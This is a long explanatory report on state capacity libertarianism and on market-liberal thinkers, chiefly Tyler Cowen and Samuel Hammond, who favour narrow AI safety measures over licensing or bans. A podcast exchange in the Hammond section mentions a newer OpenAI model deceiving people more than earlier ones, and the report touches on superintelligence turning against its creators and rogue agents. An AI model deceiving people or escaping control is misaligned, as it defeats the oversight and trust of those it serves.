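# State-capacity libertarians, market liberals and targeted AI safety measures

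## What state capacity libertarianism is, and how AI risk entered it

State capacity libertarianism is the view that free markets deserve strong support and need a capable state to maintain them. The American economist Tyler Cowen named the view in January 2020. "State capacity", a term from the study of economic development, means a government's ability to adopt a policy and carry it out competently, which is different from the government's size.

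Since 2023 several writers and institutes with this outlook, or one close to it, have argued that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Others who share this fear often want outright bans or licensing, under which a regulator must approve a powerful AI model before anyone trains or releases it. These writers and institutes mostly oppose both. They would rather have AI companies publish safety plans, report incidents and submit to outside audits, while government builds its own testing expertise and funds defensive technology. Their reasons come from a dispute about the state that libertarians were having before most of them said much about AI.

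### Cowen's post of January 2020

Cowen is a professor at George Mason University and directs the Mercatus Center there, a market-oriented research institute. On New Year's Day 2020 he published *What libertarianism has become and will become* on his long-running blog, Marginal Revolution. In the post, which gives no figures, he called the libertarian movement "pretty much hollowed out". He wrote that one branch had moved towards the alt-right and the politics of the former congressman Ron Paul, while the more respectable branch survived but won few converts. He thought old-style libertarianism had too little to offer on some large problems, especially climate change, and that the internet pushes clever people towards eclectic views. He also said that many people had left the movement, especially educated women.

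In a later column, carried by Jewish World Review, Cowen gave a kinder explanation: libertarians had at least partly won their old fights over inflation, tax rates and airline regulation, so those fights no longer defined them. Others were gloomier. Two weeks after Cowen's post, in *Libertarianism Is Dysfunctional, but Liberty Is Great* (2020), the technology investor Joe Lonsdale told the Mont Pelerin Society, an association of free-market thinkers, that American libertarianism had become a "useless, purely performative sort of politics".

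Cowen claimed that the smart libertarians had moved to state capacity libertarianism, which he defined by eleven propositions. The first is that markets and capitalism are very powerful and should get their due. The second is that capitalism needed a strong state to get started and still needs one, among other things to write good laws for intellectual property and the internet. He added that he was not calling for massive regulation of the big technology companies. The third is that a strong state is distinct from a very large or tyrannical one. He thought Denmark should have a smaller government but was still among the freer and more secure places in the world.

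Cowen also warns that rapid increases in state capacity can be very dangerous, as they were in Germany and Japan, although high state capacity is not inherently tyrannical. His critics paid little attention to this point, but it bears directly on AI, because fear of catastrophe is a recurring argument for giving governments new powers quickly.

Cowen also wrote in the post that many American failures come from too much regulation, and many others from a state that cannot fix congestion, improve schools or spend its discretionary money well. Someone who accepts both claims can want fewer rules and a better government without contradiction.

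### Hammond's reply

Samuel Hammond, then director of poverty and welfare policy at the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, responded later that month in *Three Motivations for "State Capacity Libertarianism"* (Hammond, 2020). He agreed that opinion was shifting and tried to explain why. His first explanation already included AI. He thought technologies like social media and AI could make governments and companies more efficient and far more powerful, but that they were also destabilizing. Cheap communication exposes official corruption and makes crowds easier to mobilize, so a weak state may fall into anarchy or resort to Chinese-style high-tech surveillance. Hammond concluded that liberal countries need a state able to keep public order, with protections for privacy and civil liberties built into the technology.

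Hammond's second motivation was irritation with bad government service. A person can hail a car or pay the rent with a few taps, but needs a pen, paper and time in a queue to get a passport. Some older libertarians want dealing with government to be inconvenient. Hammond cited David Boaz of the Cato Institute, who said that the one law he would abolish was tax withholding, on the theory that people who had to write a cheque each year would never pay so much. Hammond argued that disgust with government has helped strongmen who promise to clean it up, and has not made government smaller. He preferred Estonia's approach, where electronic administration made taxes automatic, removed much of the burden of starting a business and shrank the public workforce.

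The third motivation was diffuse authority. When many bodies can each veto a project, little gets built and nobody is to blame. San Francisco's mayor wanted more housing, but she was losing to the city council and to homeowners who fought even modest reforms. Hammond saw this as a city government too weak to act, though most people would call it too much government.

Hammond found state capacity hard to define rigorously, so he explained it through Alberta's rat control program. In 1951 Alberta's agriculture minister released a report arguing that the Canadian province should ban rats. Alberta then set up a control zone along its border with Saskatchewan, sent armed investigators to patrol it, handed out free poison and taught the public to kill rats on sight. About seventy years later the province was still free of rats, at a cost of $377,000 a year. On this account, a government has capacity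 when it can adopt a policy and get it faithfully carried out, through some mixture of competence, credibility and political will. The policy need not be a good one, and Hammond said outright that using the same methods on human beings would be evil. Albertans are protected from that by Canada's constitution and humane culture, and by the agriculture ministry's narrow job. The example therefore supports a more specific idea than strong government, namely a small office that is good at one task and has no general powers.

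Hammond was sympathetic but rejected the label, partly because it is a mouthful and also because he thought it a contradiction in terms. American libertarianism descends from Jefferson and from a romantic view of settlers resisting a distant government. Hammond borrowed the economist Arnold Kling's point that libertarians see politics as a contest between liberty and coercion, while conservatives see it as one between civilization and barbarism. Hammond's three motivations were all worries that civilization might collapse or slowly decline, so he considered Cowen's term "a species of conservatism".

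### The libertarian objections

Traditional libertarians were unconvinced, partly because they found the idea vague. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Tyler Cowen on "State Capacity Libertarianism" II*, the law professor Ilya Somin gave it a qualified "no". He objected that Cowen had not said how to measure capacity, or how to tell where a government should build it and where the state should keep out. If Cowen only wanted government to do a good job of the tasks that nearly all libertarians already assign to it, Somin saw little new in the theory. He also questioned whether state capacity makes societies rich, since a rich society can afford a capable state that did little to create its wealth. And he thought the largest gains require no new capacity, because a government that can zone land, restrict immigration and fight a war on drugs can also do 10 or 20 percent less of each. This is a good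 argument about zoning, but it is much less useful for a hazard that government has not yet begun to handle.

The more serious objection comes from public choice theory, the branch of economics that treats politicians, voters and officials as people who respond to their own incentives. The economist David Henderson made it in *The Meaning of Libertarianism*, published by the Hoover Institution. Politicians and officials spend other people's money and seldom suffer the consequences of a bad rule. A voter who works hard to improve government gets only a tiny share of the benefit, so few bother. Nobody should expect people with those incentives to use new powers well, and the powers remain after the people who created them have left. Henderson wrote that state capacity libertarians might not want to jail anyone over drugs, but a state with large capacity can more easily do it anyway. Somin similarly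 argued that the more areas a strong state controls, the harder it is for voters to keep track of it.

A second public-choice argument concerns capture, in which an industry or other special interest comes to control the body meant to restrain it. Law & Liberty's *The Inadequacy of State Capacity Libertarianism* is friendlier to energetic government than Henderson is, but it raises concerns about rent-seeking, the pursuit of income through political favour. The original American constitution made such favours hard to get, since a bill had to pass two chambers and survive a presidential veto. Congress has since delegated much of its power to agencies, which makes capture much easier. The essay therefore calls for state capacity that is "focused, restrained, and, where possible, competitive".

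On capture, Hammond replied that weak states get captured too. An underfunded regulator whose staff come from the industry and return to it is easier to capture than an independent agency with career civil servants, competitive salaries and strong internal watchdogs. Handing power down to local government does not help either, because there are powerful interests at that level too, as in San Francisco. He compared shrinking the state as a general remedy to amputating a broken arm, though he granted that it is sometimes the best cure for capture.

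This is a fair answer to half of the objection. Good pay and career staff may prevent industry from capturing an agency, but they do nothing to stop a bad government from using it, and a competent agency is more useful to such a government than an incompetent one. Hammond's only safeguards against abuse are the ones that protect the Albertans, namely law, culture and a narrow remit. Anyone who takes both dangers seriously, and who also thinks that AI might be catastrophic, has a reason to prefer measures that give officials knowledge over measures that give them a veto, because there is much less to gain from capturing a duty to publish test results than from capturing an office that can withhold permission.

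Part of the dispute was over what "state capacity" means. Henderson had pointed out that American spending per school pupil, adjusted for inflation, rose by about 40 percent in 29 years, and concluded that poor schools could not be a failure of state capacity. In a comment on Henderson's (2020) Econlib post about his article, a reader objected that Noel Johnson and Mark Koyama, the economists Cowen relied on, define capacity by how well a state does its tasks, not by how many it takes on or how much it spends. Henderson replied that the reader might well be right, but that Cowen "sure didn't make it clear".

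Other critics rejected the focus on the state. A writer for the American Institute for Economic Research, a free-market institute in Massachusetts, accused Cowen of a "nation-state fallacy", the assumption that if government doesn't deal with a social problem, nobody will. He argued that private bodies can make rules, enforce contracts and compete to do it better, but admitted that he often struggles to give examples when friends ask. Kling's *Should libertarians heart state capacity?* gives the example of the Internet Engineering Task Force, a private coalition that writes technical rules for the internet. The Mises Institute, at the radical end of the movement, published a reply saying that libertarianism "simply means 'private'", a definition that rules out state-capacity libertarianism.

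There is also some evidence on the economic claim. The economist Ryan H. Murphy, Murphy (2020), was an author of *Assessing State Capacity Libertarianism*, an article in the *Cato Journal* that tests whether free markets and capable states reinforce each other. Its regressions relate a country's later growth to its economic freedom (EF), its state capacity (SC) and the product of the two:

growth = α·EF + β·SC + γ·(EF × SC) + controls

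The controls include income per head and, in the fullest versions, fixed differences between countries and between periods. If Cowen is right that markets work better with a strong state behind them, γ should be positive. When capacity was measured by a standard index of government effectiveness, γ was negative and statistically significant in all four versions. In the fullest one, economic freedom had an effect of 0.52 on growth at an average level of state capacity, compared with 0.76 in the same regression without the product term. The article concludes that freedom and capacity are, to a first approximation, substitutes, though it does not find that capacity is useless. The result counts against Cowen's theory of growth, but it provides very little evidence about whether a government could cope with a dangerous technology, since growth over five or ten years does not measure that.

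### Cowen on AI and existential risk

In 2023, Hammond moved toward wanting a capable state to deal with AI in a series of essays called "AI and Leviathan". He discussed them on TechFreedom's *AI and State Capacity*, a podcast episode about whether government institutions can cope with AI. Cowen instead argued for going ahead with AI in Marginal Revolution's *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (March 2023), which addressed existential risk, the risk that AI destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects.

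Cowen wrote that nearly all living Americans had known only American dominance, with the safety it brought, and an absence of truly radical technological change. AI, in his view, was about to end that absence. Nobody at the start of the printing press foresaw its results, which included the scientific revolution and, later, the writings of Lenin and Hitler, and he argued that nobody can foresee the results of AI either. He therefore favored "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario as pretty unlikely and existential risk as a distant possibility like all the others. He distrusted long chains of argument that end in doom because destroying is easier than creating, which makes a story of destruction easier to tell than a story of how things hold together. As a result, he thought, people who keep arguing about an open future will talk themselves into pessimism.

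He anticipated the objection that you wouldn't board a plane if you were radically uncertain whether it could land. He answered that staying on the ground is not an option. In his view, the quiet period was ending anyway, with war in Ukraine and a threat to Taiwan, so the choice was whether to get something in return for the upheaval. He argued that "we should take the plunge" because AI could bring immense benefits, help against other existential risks and prolong American leadership. He thought a pause would let China catch up, and he did not believe that international cooperation was possible.

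The blogger Scott Alexander objected in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* that ignorance about what a technology will do is no evidence that it is safe. The objection only partly applies to Cowen, because his case for the plunge also rests on the benefits, on China and on the end of the quiet period. Still, his post relies heavily on the claim that all scenarios are distant, which is weak. Any one detailed story about AI is unlikely, but "People lose control of very capable AI systems, one way or another" covers a great many stories, and agnosticism gives no reason to call it improbable.

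Even if every step of Cowen's argument holds, it applies only to halting or slowing AI development, so it doesn't rule out narrower measures. He favoured at least one such measure, constructive work on alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend), and had funded some of it through his grant programme, Emergent Ventures.

By January 2026 AI had become central to Cowen's idea of state capacity. In *Does America Need a Deeper State to Save It?*, a debate with the political scientist Francis Fukuyama published by The UnPopulist, he named two big current state-capacity issues: whether growth, for which AI was the best hope, would let the United States carry its debt, and how fast government could bring AI into its own work. He praised federal policy for leaving AI alone, or for overriding state laws about it, and called the results so far excellent. When he cited the building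 of advanced AI as an American success, Fukuyama objected that this was private investment and had nothing to do with state capacity. Cowen replied that the government supports the effort and "knows when to leave them alone". This usage counts restraint as a form of capacity, so two people can both want a capable state and disagree completely about what it should do with AI.

### Who belongs to the group

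Three neighbouring groups need to be distinguished. The abundance movement consists of writers and institutes who want government to remove barriers to building and to invest in growth, science and infrastructure. Fukuyama's complaints in that debate are typical of the movement: procurement rules run to thousands of pages, officials are punished for breaking rules but never promoted for results, and California's high-speed railway has only a few kilometres of track. The movement's aims overlap with Cowen's ninth proposition, which favours infrastructure, science subsidies and nuclear power. The movement also has a left wing. Statecraft's *How to Build State Capacity* records a panel on which Hammond spoke from the right and Jennifer Pahlka, a founder of the US Digital Service, from the left. The host asked whether the two sides could form a coalition if they meant entirely different things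 by a government that works.

Market liberals favour free markets and limited government by default but accept public action against serious harms to others. "Classical liberal" means the same. Cowen thought that term begged the question, but the Law & Liberty essay defines classical liberals as more willing than most modern libertarians to admit that individual freedom can cause social harms and that government should help reduce them. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *Before Leviathan Wakes* (2026), Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, calls the term mainly a label that "grown-up libertarians" use to set themselves apart from adolescent ones. He regards the state as "a kind of tragic necessity".

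Accelerationists hold that AI should develop as fast as possible and that AI-specific safety rules do more harm than good. They are easy to confuse with market liberals, who are also suspicious of regulators, but the two groups differ in what they believe about the technology. In *AI Will Save the World*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) dismisses the idea of software that decides to kill humanity as something out of the movies.

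This report focuses on people who accept a serious chance of AI catastrophe and prefer narrow measures to licensing or bans. This excludes accelerationists and safety advocates who want an approval regime. Some cases will stay doubtful because "serious" is a loose word and few of these writers give a probability. Cowen, who coined the term "state capacity libertarianism", was clearly outside the group, at least as of 2023, because he thought AI catastrophe a distant possibility. Hammond belongs to the group even though he rejected the label.

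Many of the others would not call themselves state capacity libertarians either. Cowen called the name "entirely non-sticky", and it did not stick. The blog 200-Proof Liberals (2020) interpreted his post as an attempt to get readers to form a more definite school of thought and to find a better name for it. Ball says in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, that he writes from a classical liberal and pro-progress perspective. He told Robert Wiblin in an interview that AI-assisted bioweapons research is obviously "a real threat model", but according to Compact's *AI and the Crisis of 'Classical Liberalism'*, he has also said that he opposes almost all AI regulation. In 2026, he and Ben Buchanan, who had advised the Biden administration on AI, called for guardrails against catastrophic risk in a *New York Times* article. Accelerationists who had been his allies denounced him on X as a "safetyist".

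## Samuel Hammond's "AI and Leviathan"

Hammond fears AI mainly for what it could do to governments. In *AI and Leviathan* (2023), AI turns on its makers late, after the institutions that might have stopped it are gone. The series of three essays first ran in his newsletter, Second Best, and was published by the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that tries to bridge the cultures of Silicon Valley and Washington. Hammond is now its chief economist. "Leviathan" was Thomas Hobbes's name for a sovereign strong enough to stop people from fighting each other. Hammond thinks AI could make this sovereign either all-seeing or helpless, and he wants to avoid both outcomes.

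### The x-ray glasses

Part I, from 23 August 2023, opens with a thought experiment in which everyone suddenly gets cheap glasses that let them see through walls and clothing, including in old photographs and videos. You might catch a friend's thyroid cancer early, but you could also look into your neighbour's bedroom. Privacy and security collapse without anyone breaking a lock or hacking a device, because people designed their houses, clothes and habits for a world where they could see only visible light.

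Hammond lists three ways society could respond. People could give up on privacy and get used to nudity, which he calls cultural evolution. They could wear lead underwear and line their walls, which he calls mitigation and adaptation. Or government could ban or restrict the glasses, which would require officials to inspect people's eyewear and punish offenders. He rules out a voluntary agreement to leave the glasses at home because the situation is a prisoner's dilemma. Each person is better off with a pair whatever the others do, so everybody ends up with one, even if they would all prefer a world without them.

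He thinks the glasses are "barely a metaphor" for AI. A big enough neural network can extract whatever signal is hidden in noisy data, and it keeps getting cheaper to use. Researchers can already make out people in a room from the way their bodies disturb its WiFi signal. AI can identify someone by their gait or work out what they are typing from the sound. His claim that a snapshot of a face can serve as a polygraph with over 93 percent accuracy is harder to believe, but his argument doesn't depend on it. The same ability restores ancient scrolls and finds new galaxies in old surveys, so Hammond doesn't want to get rid of it.

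Hammond accepts that most people would do no harm with such tools, and he expects dangerous misuse of AI to be about as rare as terrorism. But he argues that even a rare danger can lead to rules for everyone, citing what the essayist Nassim Taleb calls the minority rule. Fewer than 2 percent of Americans have a peanut allergy, for example, yet many shared spaces ban peanuts.

Terrorism had the same effect. Before September 2001, airport security was almost invisible and you could drive from Canada to the United States without a passport. Then 19 hijackers killed nearly 3,000 people, anthrax letters killed five more, and Richard Reid tried to light a bomb in his shoe. The government responded with passenger screening, the Patriot Act and new surveillance programmes. Hammond considers this an overreaction, and cites an estimate that the fear of flying caused 1,600 extra road deaths in the following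 year. But the measures outlasted the fear, and officials have since used some of them against domestic threats.

AI could spread airport-style security to places that have no gates. An airport can search everyone at the door because travellers who object have to travel another way. A park or a corner shop relies on strangers behaving decently. If any stranger might be carrying the equivalent of x-ray glasses or a bioweapon, more and more places will start to work like airports, which Hammond describes as small surveillance states. Many cautious owners and officials could bring this about without a tyrant.

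Hammond says this is not an argument for pausing AI, "even if we could". The benefits and dangers come from the same capability, so he thinks people should try to master it. A more practical reason is that in the most tolerable ending to the glasses story, people line their walls, and the equivalent defense against AI requires more AI. He therefore wants to speed up defensive AI so that adapting becomes easier than policing.

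Hammond expected frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, to need new oversight as they grew more powerful. But he rejected both licensing like the Food and Drug Administration's and the opposite policy of releasing powerful new models to everyone as soon as their training ends. He thinks open-source models are an essential check on a monopoly by the state or a few companies. But if offensive tools spread faster than defences, open-source models could help create the AI Leviathan that their advocates fear most.

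### Printing presses, revolts and telegraphs

In Part I, Hammond argues from history that an information technology can bring down a political order, linking the English Civil War to cheap print. The press was about two centuries old when the war began, but English printing was only then starting to grow quickly. The first King James Bible had appeared thirty years earlier. Print made people aware that their neighbours thought differently, and it let religious dissenters find each other, especially after Parliament's control of the press nearly collapsed in 1643. Meanwhile, Parliament was contesting the Crown's authority. The quarrels escalated until Parliament's side killed the king. Hammond admits that the immediate causes were many and complex, but he thinks the larger story is one of disruptive technology.

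Hammond widened the argument in Part II, which the Foundation for American Innovation posted five days later. In the early 2000s, people who worried about internet safety meant identity theft, cybercrime and child exploitation. Hammond thinks the internet's indirect effects on politics were far larger than these real problems. Online mobilization destabilized governments all over the world and toppled some in the Arab Spring. He says people in the AI safety debate are making the same mistake by concentrating on AI's direct effects, such as job loss or human extinction. China's rulers had studied the revolts in Egypt and Tunisia and tightened their control of the internet. By 2023 their regulators had drafted rules requiring user verification and security reviews for systems like ChatGPT.

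To explain why information technology should have such effects, Hammond turns to the economist Ronald Coase, who asked why companies exist when people could simply contract with each other in a market. Coase's answer was that finding a contractor, bargaining with him and checking his work all carry transaction costs, and when these are high enough, it is cheaper to hire employees and give them orders. Hammond applies this to the state. People could in principle own the air above their land and sell factories permission to pollute it, but the haggling would never end, so a government taxes pollution instead. If a new technology makes it much cheaper to find people, bargain with them or monitor them, the best size for a government changes as well, and a government that fails to adjust is in trouble.

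Hammond's best evidence is a study of the American federal bureaucracy between 1817 and 1905 by the economists Nicola Mastrorocco and Edoardo Teso. Railways and telegraphs reached different parts of the country at different times, which let them isolate the effect of communications far better than a civil war with many causes would. They found that politicians' growing ability to monitor distant officials was an important cause of the bureaucracy's growth.

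Hammond expects AI to make liberal governments lose power relative to everyone else, whereas the study suggests that AI would enlarge the state by making monitoring even cheaper. If AI provided an almost perfect lie detector, the police might not be able to use it on an American, because the Fifth Amendment protects him from having to incriminate himself. That protection doesn't restrain his employer. Federal law does forbid employers to compel a polygraph test, but nobody could enforce that law once a secret recording of someone's face was enough. The most invasive monitoring would therefore move into private hands. Companies also adopt AI faster than government agencies do.

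Hammond's two fears, the collapse of public authority and the surveillance state, are partly stages of one process, because a government that sees its authority slipping away will be tempted to impose totalitarian controls. He wants liberal democracies to act early by using AI inside government, giving up the functions that AI makes obsolete and working out a new social contract.

### Which institutions survive

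Part III, which the Foundation for American Innovation posted on 11 September, starts from the assumption that widely available AI will be at least as destabilizing as the printing press. Hammond calls this his null hypothesis, meaning that he will hold it until something refutes it. He then imagines how the next two decades would go if the American government barely adapted.

Hammond uses ride-hailing as his model for what happens. Cities licensed taxis, and the service was poor. Uber and Lyft made it very easy to find a ride, policed drivers through ratings and set prices with software. Within about five years, the taxis' share of such trips in New York fell from roughly 90 percent to 10 percent. The taxi commission remained, but competing private platforms now governed most rides. Hammond calls this a regime change in miniature. Traditional taxis often survive only through legal privileges,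 such as special access to the airport.

The same thing happens to much of the government in his scenario. The institutions in most danger are those that exist because information was scarce or monitoring was expensive. Automated monitoring and reputation systems replace food and workplace inspectors. Lawsuits written with AI help overwhelm the courts, and commercial disputes move to private arbitration by AI judges. The Internal Revenue Service audits fewer people because AI accountants make everyone's affairs more complicated. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has little left to do once cars drive themselves. Some high-trust countries respond with sweeping civil service reforms, but in the United States the filibuster, judicial review, procurement rules and public-sector unions block them. The federal government is left with a few core functions and many contracts with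 companies like Palantir and SpaceX.

In the resulting order, which Hammond calls techno-feudalism, landlords make plenty of rules. By the 2040s many Americans live in walled company towns where checkpoints scan every vehicle, and few people venture outside because of the militias. Hammond sees some advantages in private provision, since companies compete and sign explicit contracts, and a customer who dislikes the terms can leave. But the companies don't have to respect anyone's constitutional rights, and their landlords keep people under surveillance even after the state collapses.

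The scenario ends around 2045 with engineers in a free city in Solano County, California. They have just trained a superintelligence on a fusion-powered computer and want to switch it on. Years before, Washington had required safety evaluations of the most powerful models, but that system broke down once very fast computers became common. Nobody is left with the authority to stop the engineers. Hammond concludes that "the order of AI risks matters", because the earlier stages can wreck the institutions that people will need in the last one.

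This is the most original step in the series. It explains how Hammond can assume in the same scenario that alignment gets easier as models grow and still take existential risk seriously. It also gives someone who thinks superintelligence is decades away a reason to care now whether government works. Hammond called the scenario's dates "informed speculation", and little in the argument depends on them.

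### The narrow corridor

Hammond's picture of a country balanced between two disasters comes from *The Narrow Corridor*, in which the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that liberty survives only while the state and society are about equally strong. In their terms, an absent Leviathan is a state too weak to keep order or protect rights, and a despotic Leviathan is one that society is too weak to restrain. In Part II Hammond compared Switzerland with Afghanistan, which both have mountains and clans. Switzerland is among the most decentralized countries on earth, but its 26 cantons belong to a working legal order. Afghanistan's weak state left an opening for the Taliban.

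Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) rebuilt the argument on this framework in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*. Justin Bullock is a scholar of public administration, and Séb Krier works at Google DeepMind. The paper defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that matches or beats the 90th percentile of skilled adults across a wide range of cognitive tasks. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Future-Proofing Governance in the Age of AGI*, Bullock compares free government to a high-wire act and every big leap in technology to a gust of wind.

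The corridor is narrow because the state and society both keep trying to gain power, and new technology can suddenly help either one. AGI helps both by letting governments watch people in far more detail and letting individuals build financial structures and false identities too intricate for officials to follow. Bullock and colleagues describe three channels through which AGI affects government.

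So far agencies have mostly used AI to sort data and advise officials, but AGI could take over individual decisions that need judgment. This might make government fairer. The tax authorities audit many poor families who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, partly because their returns are simple enough for crude software to check, and a more capable system could handle the complicated returns of the rich. But nobody can punish an AI, and if many agencies rely on the same flawed model, they will all make its mistakes at once.

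AI may also change the structure of agencies by moving decisions from caseworkers to a central system. This can be quick and consistent, but it leaves a handful of people running everything unless someone deliberately builds in other sources of control. Bullock and colleagues consider such concentrated control incompatible with a free society.

The remaining channel is democratic input. Researchers are experimenting with "digital twins", AI models of individual citizens that might one day vote or comment on their behalf. Governments could use them to learn much more about what people want. But the models could also misrepresent people or be manipulated, and citizens who leave politics to a proxy may lose the habit of taking part.

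"AI and Leviathan" describes how perfect enforcement could lead to despotism without anyone seeking it. In 2022 American regulators had Tesla recall its self-driving software because it rolled slowly through stop signs at empty junctions. The software had learned this from human drivers, who often do it. Legislators made it illegal expecting traffic officers to use their discretion. When monitoring costs almost nothing, that discretion disappears, and a tolerable law becomes oppressive even though its wording is the same.

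Bullock and colleagues recommend privacy-enhancing technologies, such as methods for analysing encrypted data without reading it, and research on explaining what AI systems do. They want agencies to combine AI with human judgment and oversight, and lawmakers to update the rules on private use of AGI, including antitrust law. They favour new tools for public deliberation, with safeguards against misuse. Above all, they want governments to plan for AGI before it arrives, through forecasting, threat modelling and small experiments.

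Most of these are aims and not yet policies. For example, when privacy conflicts with public safety, the paper suggests legal procedures for "authorized privacy piercing" in well-defined circumstances, but the hard part is deciding who gives the authorization and who can refuse it. The paper is more useful for identifying ways to leave the corridor than for explaining how to stay in it.

### What Hammond proposes

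Hammond made his best-known proposal before the series, in May 2023. His Politico article *We Need a Manhattan Project for AI Safety* opens with the fear that a superintelligent machine might start working against its creators, and says that many experts on global risk considered uncontrolled AI the most likely way for humanity to destroy itself. He thought there was little time. In *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023), published by the Foundation for American Innovation, he pointed out that the forecasting site Metaculus had recently predicted weak AGI, roughly the level of a college graduate on most tasks, for around 2040, and now predicted it for 2026. In July 2026, Metaculus's list of AGI questions showed a somewhat later date, August 2028.

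The proposal's name has caused confusion because others have called for a Manhattan Project to build AGI. In *The Narrow Path*, a June 2025 podcast interview by the Center for Humane Technology, a host described Hammond's proposal that way, and Hammond corrected him. He thinks having the government build AGI at a secret site would be very dangerous, and slower than leaving the work to companies.

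Hammond also did not want to restrict everything in the meantime. In *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (Wright and Hammond, 2023), a conversation with the journalist Robert Wright that same May, he was happy to let plug-ins proliferate for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, but not for GPT-5.

His "Ninety-five theses on AI" followed in 2024. In one thesis, he calls building a unified superintelligence "an ideological goal, not a fait accompli". Hammond told the Center for Humane Technology that he sees market demand for better weather forecasts, work on proteins and agents that do office work, but not much for a single agent that surpasses human beings in every way. If he is right, a government could supervise the few laboratories that are trying to build one and leave almost all of the AI industry alone. It could identify them with a compute threshold, a rule that applies only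 to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, covered such thresholds in an interview with him about the theses.

In the June 2025 interview, Hammond said that if he had a magic wand, he would impose more rigorous oversight on AI laboratories, with specific safety rules and standards for powerful AGI, and declare a "jubilee" on existing regulations in most other sectors. He thinks the two go together because the laws that hold AI back are those on health care, finance and education, not those about AI. If AI scientists could compress a century of biology into a decade, their drugs would still have to wait for a trial process that Congress wrote into law. Someone who believes this can support strict rules for a few laboratories without expecting to lose much growth.

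He also wants government to adopt AI faster. If everyone has an AI lawyer, lawsuits will multiply and overwhelm the courts unless they use AI too. Members of Congress often get only a day or two to read a thousand-page bill. They could use AI to check how the bill would affect their state or whether it contains a poison pill, and most of the congressional offices Hammond talks to already use ChatGPT, in violation of their own guidelines. He would let officials experiment first and write the rules later, like a university that waits to see where people walk before it lays the paths. But he warns that very large projects started too early can lock an agency into inferior technology.

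Hammond gives all this lower priority than keeping the American and Western lead in AI, through export controls on chips and easier permits for energy and data centres. Aza Raskin, one of the hosts, objected that this is a race towards something nobody knows how to control. Hammond answered that the biggest models had become vastly more controllable over the previous two or three years. Raskin said that o3, a newer OpenAI model, deceived people more than its predecessors had. Hammond thought such problems were solvable, and that ordinary access controls would deal with most rogue agents.

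This exchange shows that Hammond's case for speed depends on alignment being an easier problem than institutions. If alignment is hard, a Western lead is still better than a Chinese one in several respects, but it no longer protects anyone from AI itself.

Hammond's 2026 interviews suggest that his basic theory hasn't changed. Blaze Media's *The third way* presents him as rejecting both the utopian and the apocalyptic view of AI. A February interview with Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, again covered falling transaction costs, private substitutes for government, and floods of AI-written claims that paralyse courts and regulators.

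It also discussed two models for the future, Estonia, whose electronic government Hammond had already praised in 2020, and the United Arab Emirates, as a preview of government after scarcity. The second choice is striking because in the 2023 scenario he had grouped Gulf-style monarchies with Chinese-style police states and contrasted both with Estonia. When the interviewer raised the treatment of guest workers, Hammond replied that the Emirates were better than some of their neighbours, and described the country as very westernized and a force for a more secular Islam. A reader objected that the Emirates had probably supported the militia accused of mass killings in the Sudanese city of El Fasher. If rich and orderly government looks like this when it no longer needs its citizens' labour, it lies well outside the corridor, though calling the Emirates a preview is not the same as endorsing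 them.

### How much the printing press proves

The comparison with printing supports less than Hammond concludes from it. It rests largely on one country and one war, which broke out two centuries after printing was invented. That gap leaves room for many other causes. To show that printing was the decisive one, you would have to compare places with a lot of printing to similar places with little.

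More seriously, the analogy doesn't show whether AI will centralize the state or break it up. On Hammond's own account, printing caused civil wars and then helped produce the modern centralized state. Yet he expects AI to break that state up, seemingly reversing the centralization of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. Print cannot be evidence for both outcomes. It does support the weaker claim that cheap information can change what kind of government is possible.

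The prediction of collapse therefore depends on transaction costs, whose effect is also ambiguous. Easier monitoring helps tax inspectors as much as private platforms, and the telegraph study found that the telegraph made the bureaucracy grow. Hammond can predict collapse only by adding that American agencies adopt technology slowly and that the constitution restrains them more than it restrains companies. Both claims are plausible, but they describe conditions in particular governments, and governments can change those conditions. Bullock and colleagues are more careful and leave the outcome open.

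The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein start from the opposite assumption. Their null hypothesis in Forethought's *Liberalism Forever* is that today's free markets and democracies already contain most of the answers for governing the far future. They go through the standard arguments for both institutions and claim that most still hold after transformative AI arrives, and that several get stronger. But a null hypothesis only settles who has the burden of proof, so choosing one doesn't show that either side is right. For policy, Hammond only needs to show a serious chance of collapse, which would justify a good deal of preparation, provided that the preparation takes few resources and isn't dangerous in itself.

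### Whether cheap defence would prevent surveillance

The minority rule works only when excluding a danger is easier than protecting against it. If a cheap pill cured peanut allergies, nobody would ban peanuts. Similarly, if software could repair security holes faster than attackers found them, or if good ventilation stopped engineered viruses from spreading, a few malicious people would have much less influence over how everyone else lives. Hammond would agree, since he wrote in Part I that the outcome depends on the balance between offence and defence, which is why he wants to accelerate defensive AI.

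A lead-lined wall protects people without collecting information about anyone outside it, but many other defences rely on surveillance. In Hammond's scenario, the cities of the 2040s scan vehicles for contraband, log every passenger's identity and monitor waste water for engineered pathogens. Testing waste water reveals little about any one person, but logging passengers is exactly the surveillance that defensive technology was meant to avoid. A programme of defensive AI counts against the minority rule only if it favours measures like the waste-water test over measures like the passenger log, and Hammond does not draw this distinction clearly.

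His own account of airport security is another reason for caution. If the United States overreacted to terrorism, as he believes, fear and politics drove the surveillance more than any calculation of what protection was worth. Better defences might reduce the number of frightening incidents, but politicians could still overreact to those that remain.

By 2025 Hammond himself seemed less hopeful. He told the Center for Humane Technology that "some kind of surveillance state probably is going to be inevitable", and added that he wasn't calling this good or bad. He was now asking what limits it would have and who would govern it. He hoped that Western countries would develop the tools first and build protections for privacy and civil liberties into the versions they export. This is a considerable retreat from 2023, when he treated surveillance as one of the two disasters and lining the walls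 as the way to avoid them.

### Whether a stronger state would be safe

Hammond wants to fix failing government by making it more capable, which also brings it closer to a surveillance state. Bullock and colleagues, Hammond among them, explicitly acknowledge that the capacity that improves public services also risks a slide into authoritarianism. They recommend safeguards and hope that citizens gain power from AI as fast as officials do.

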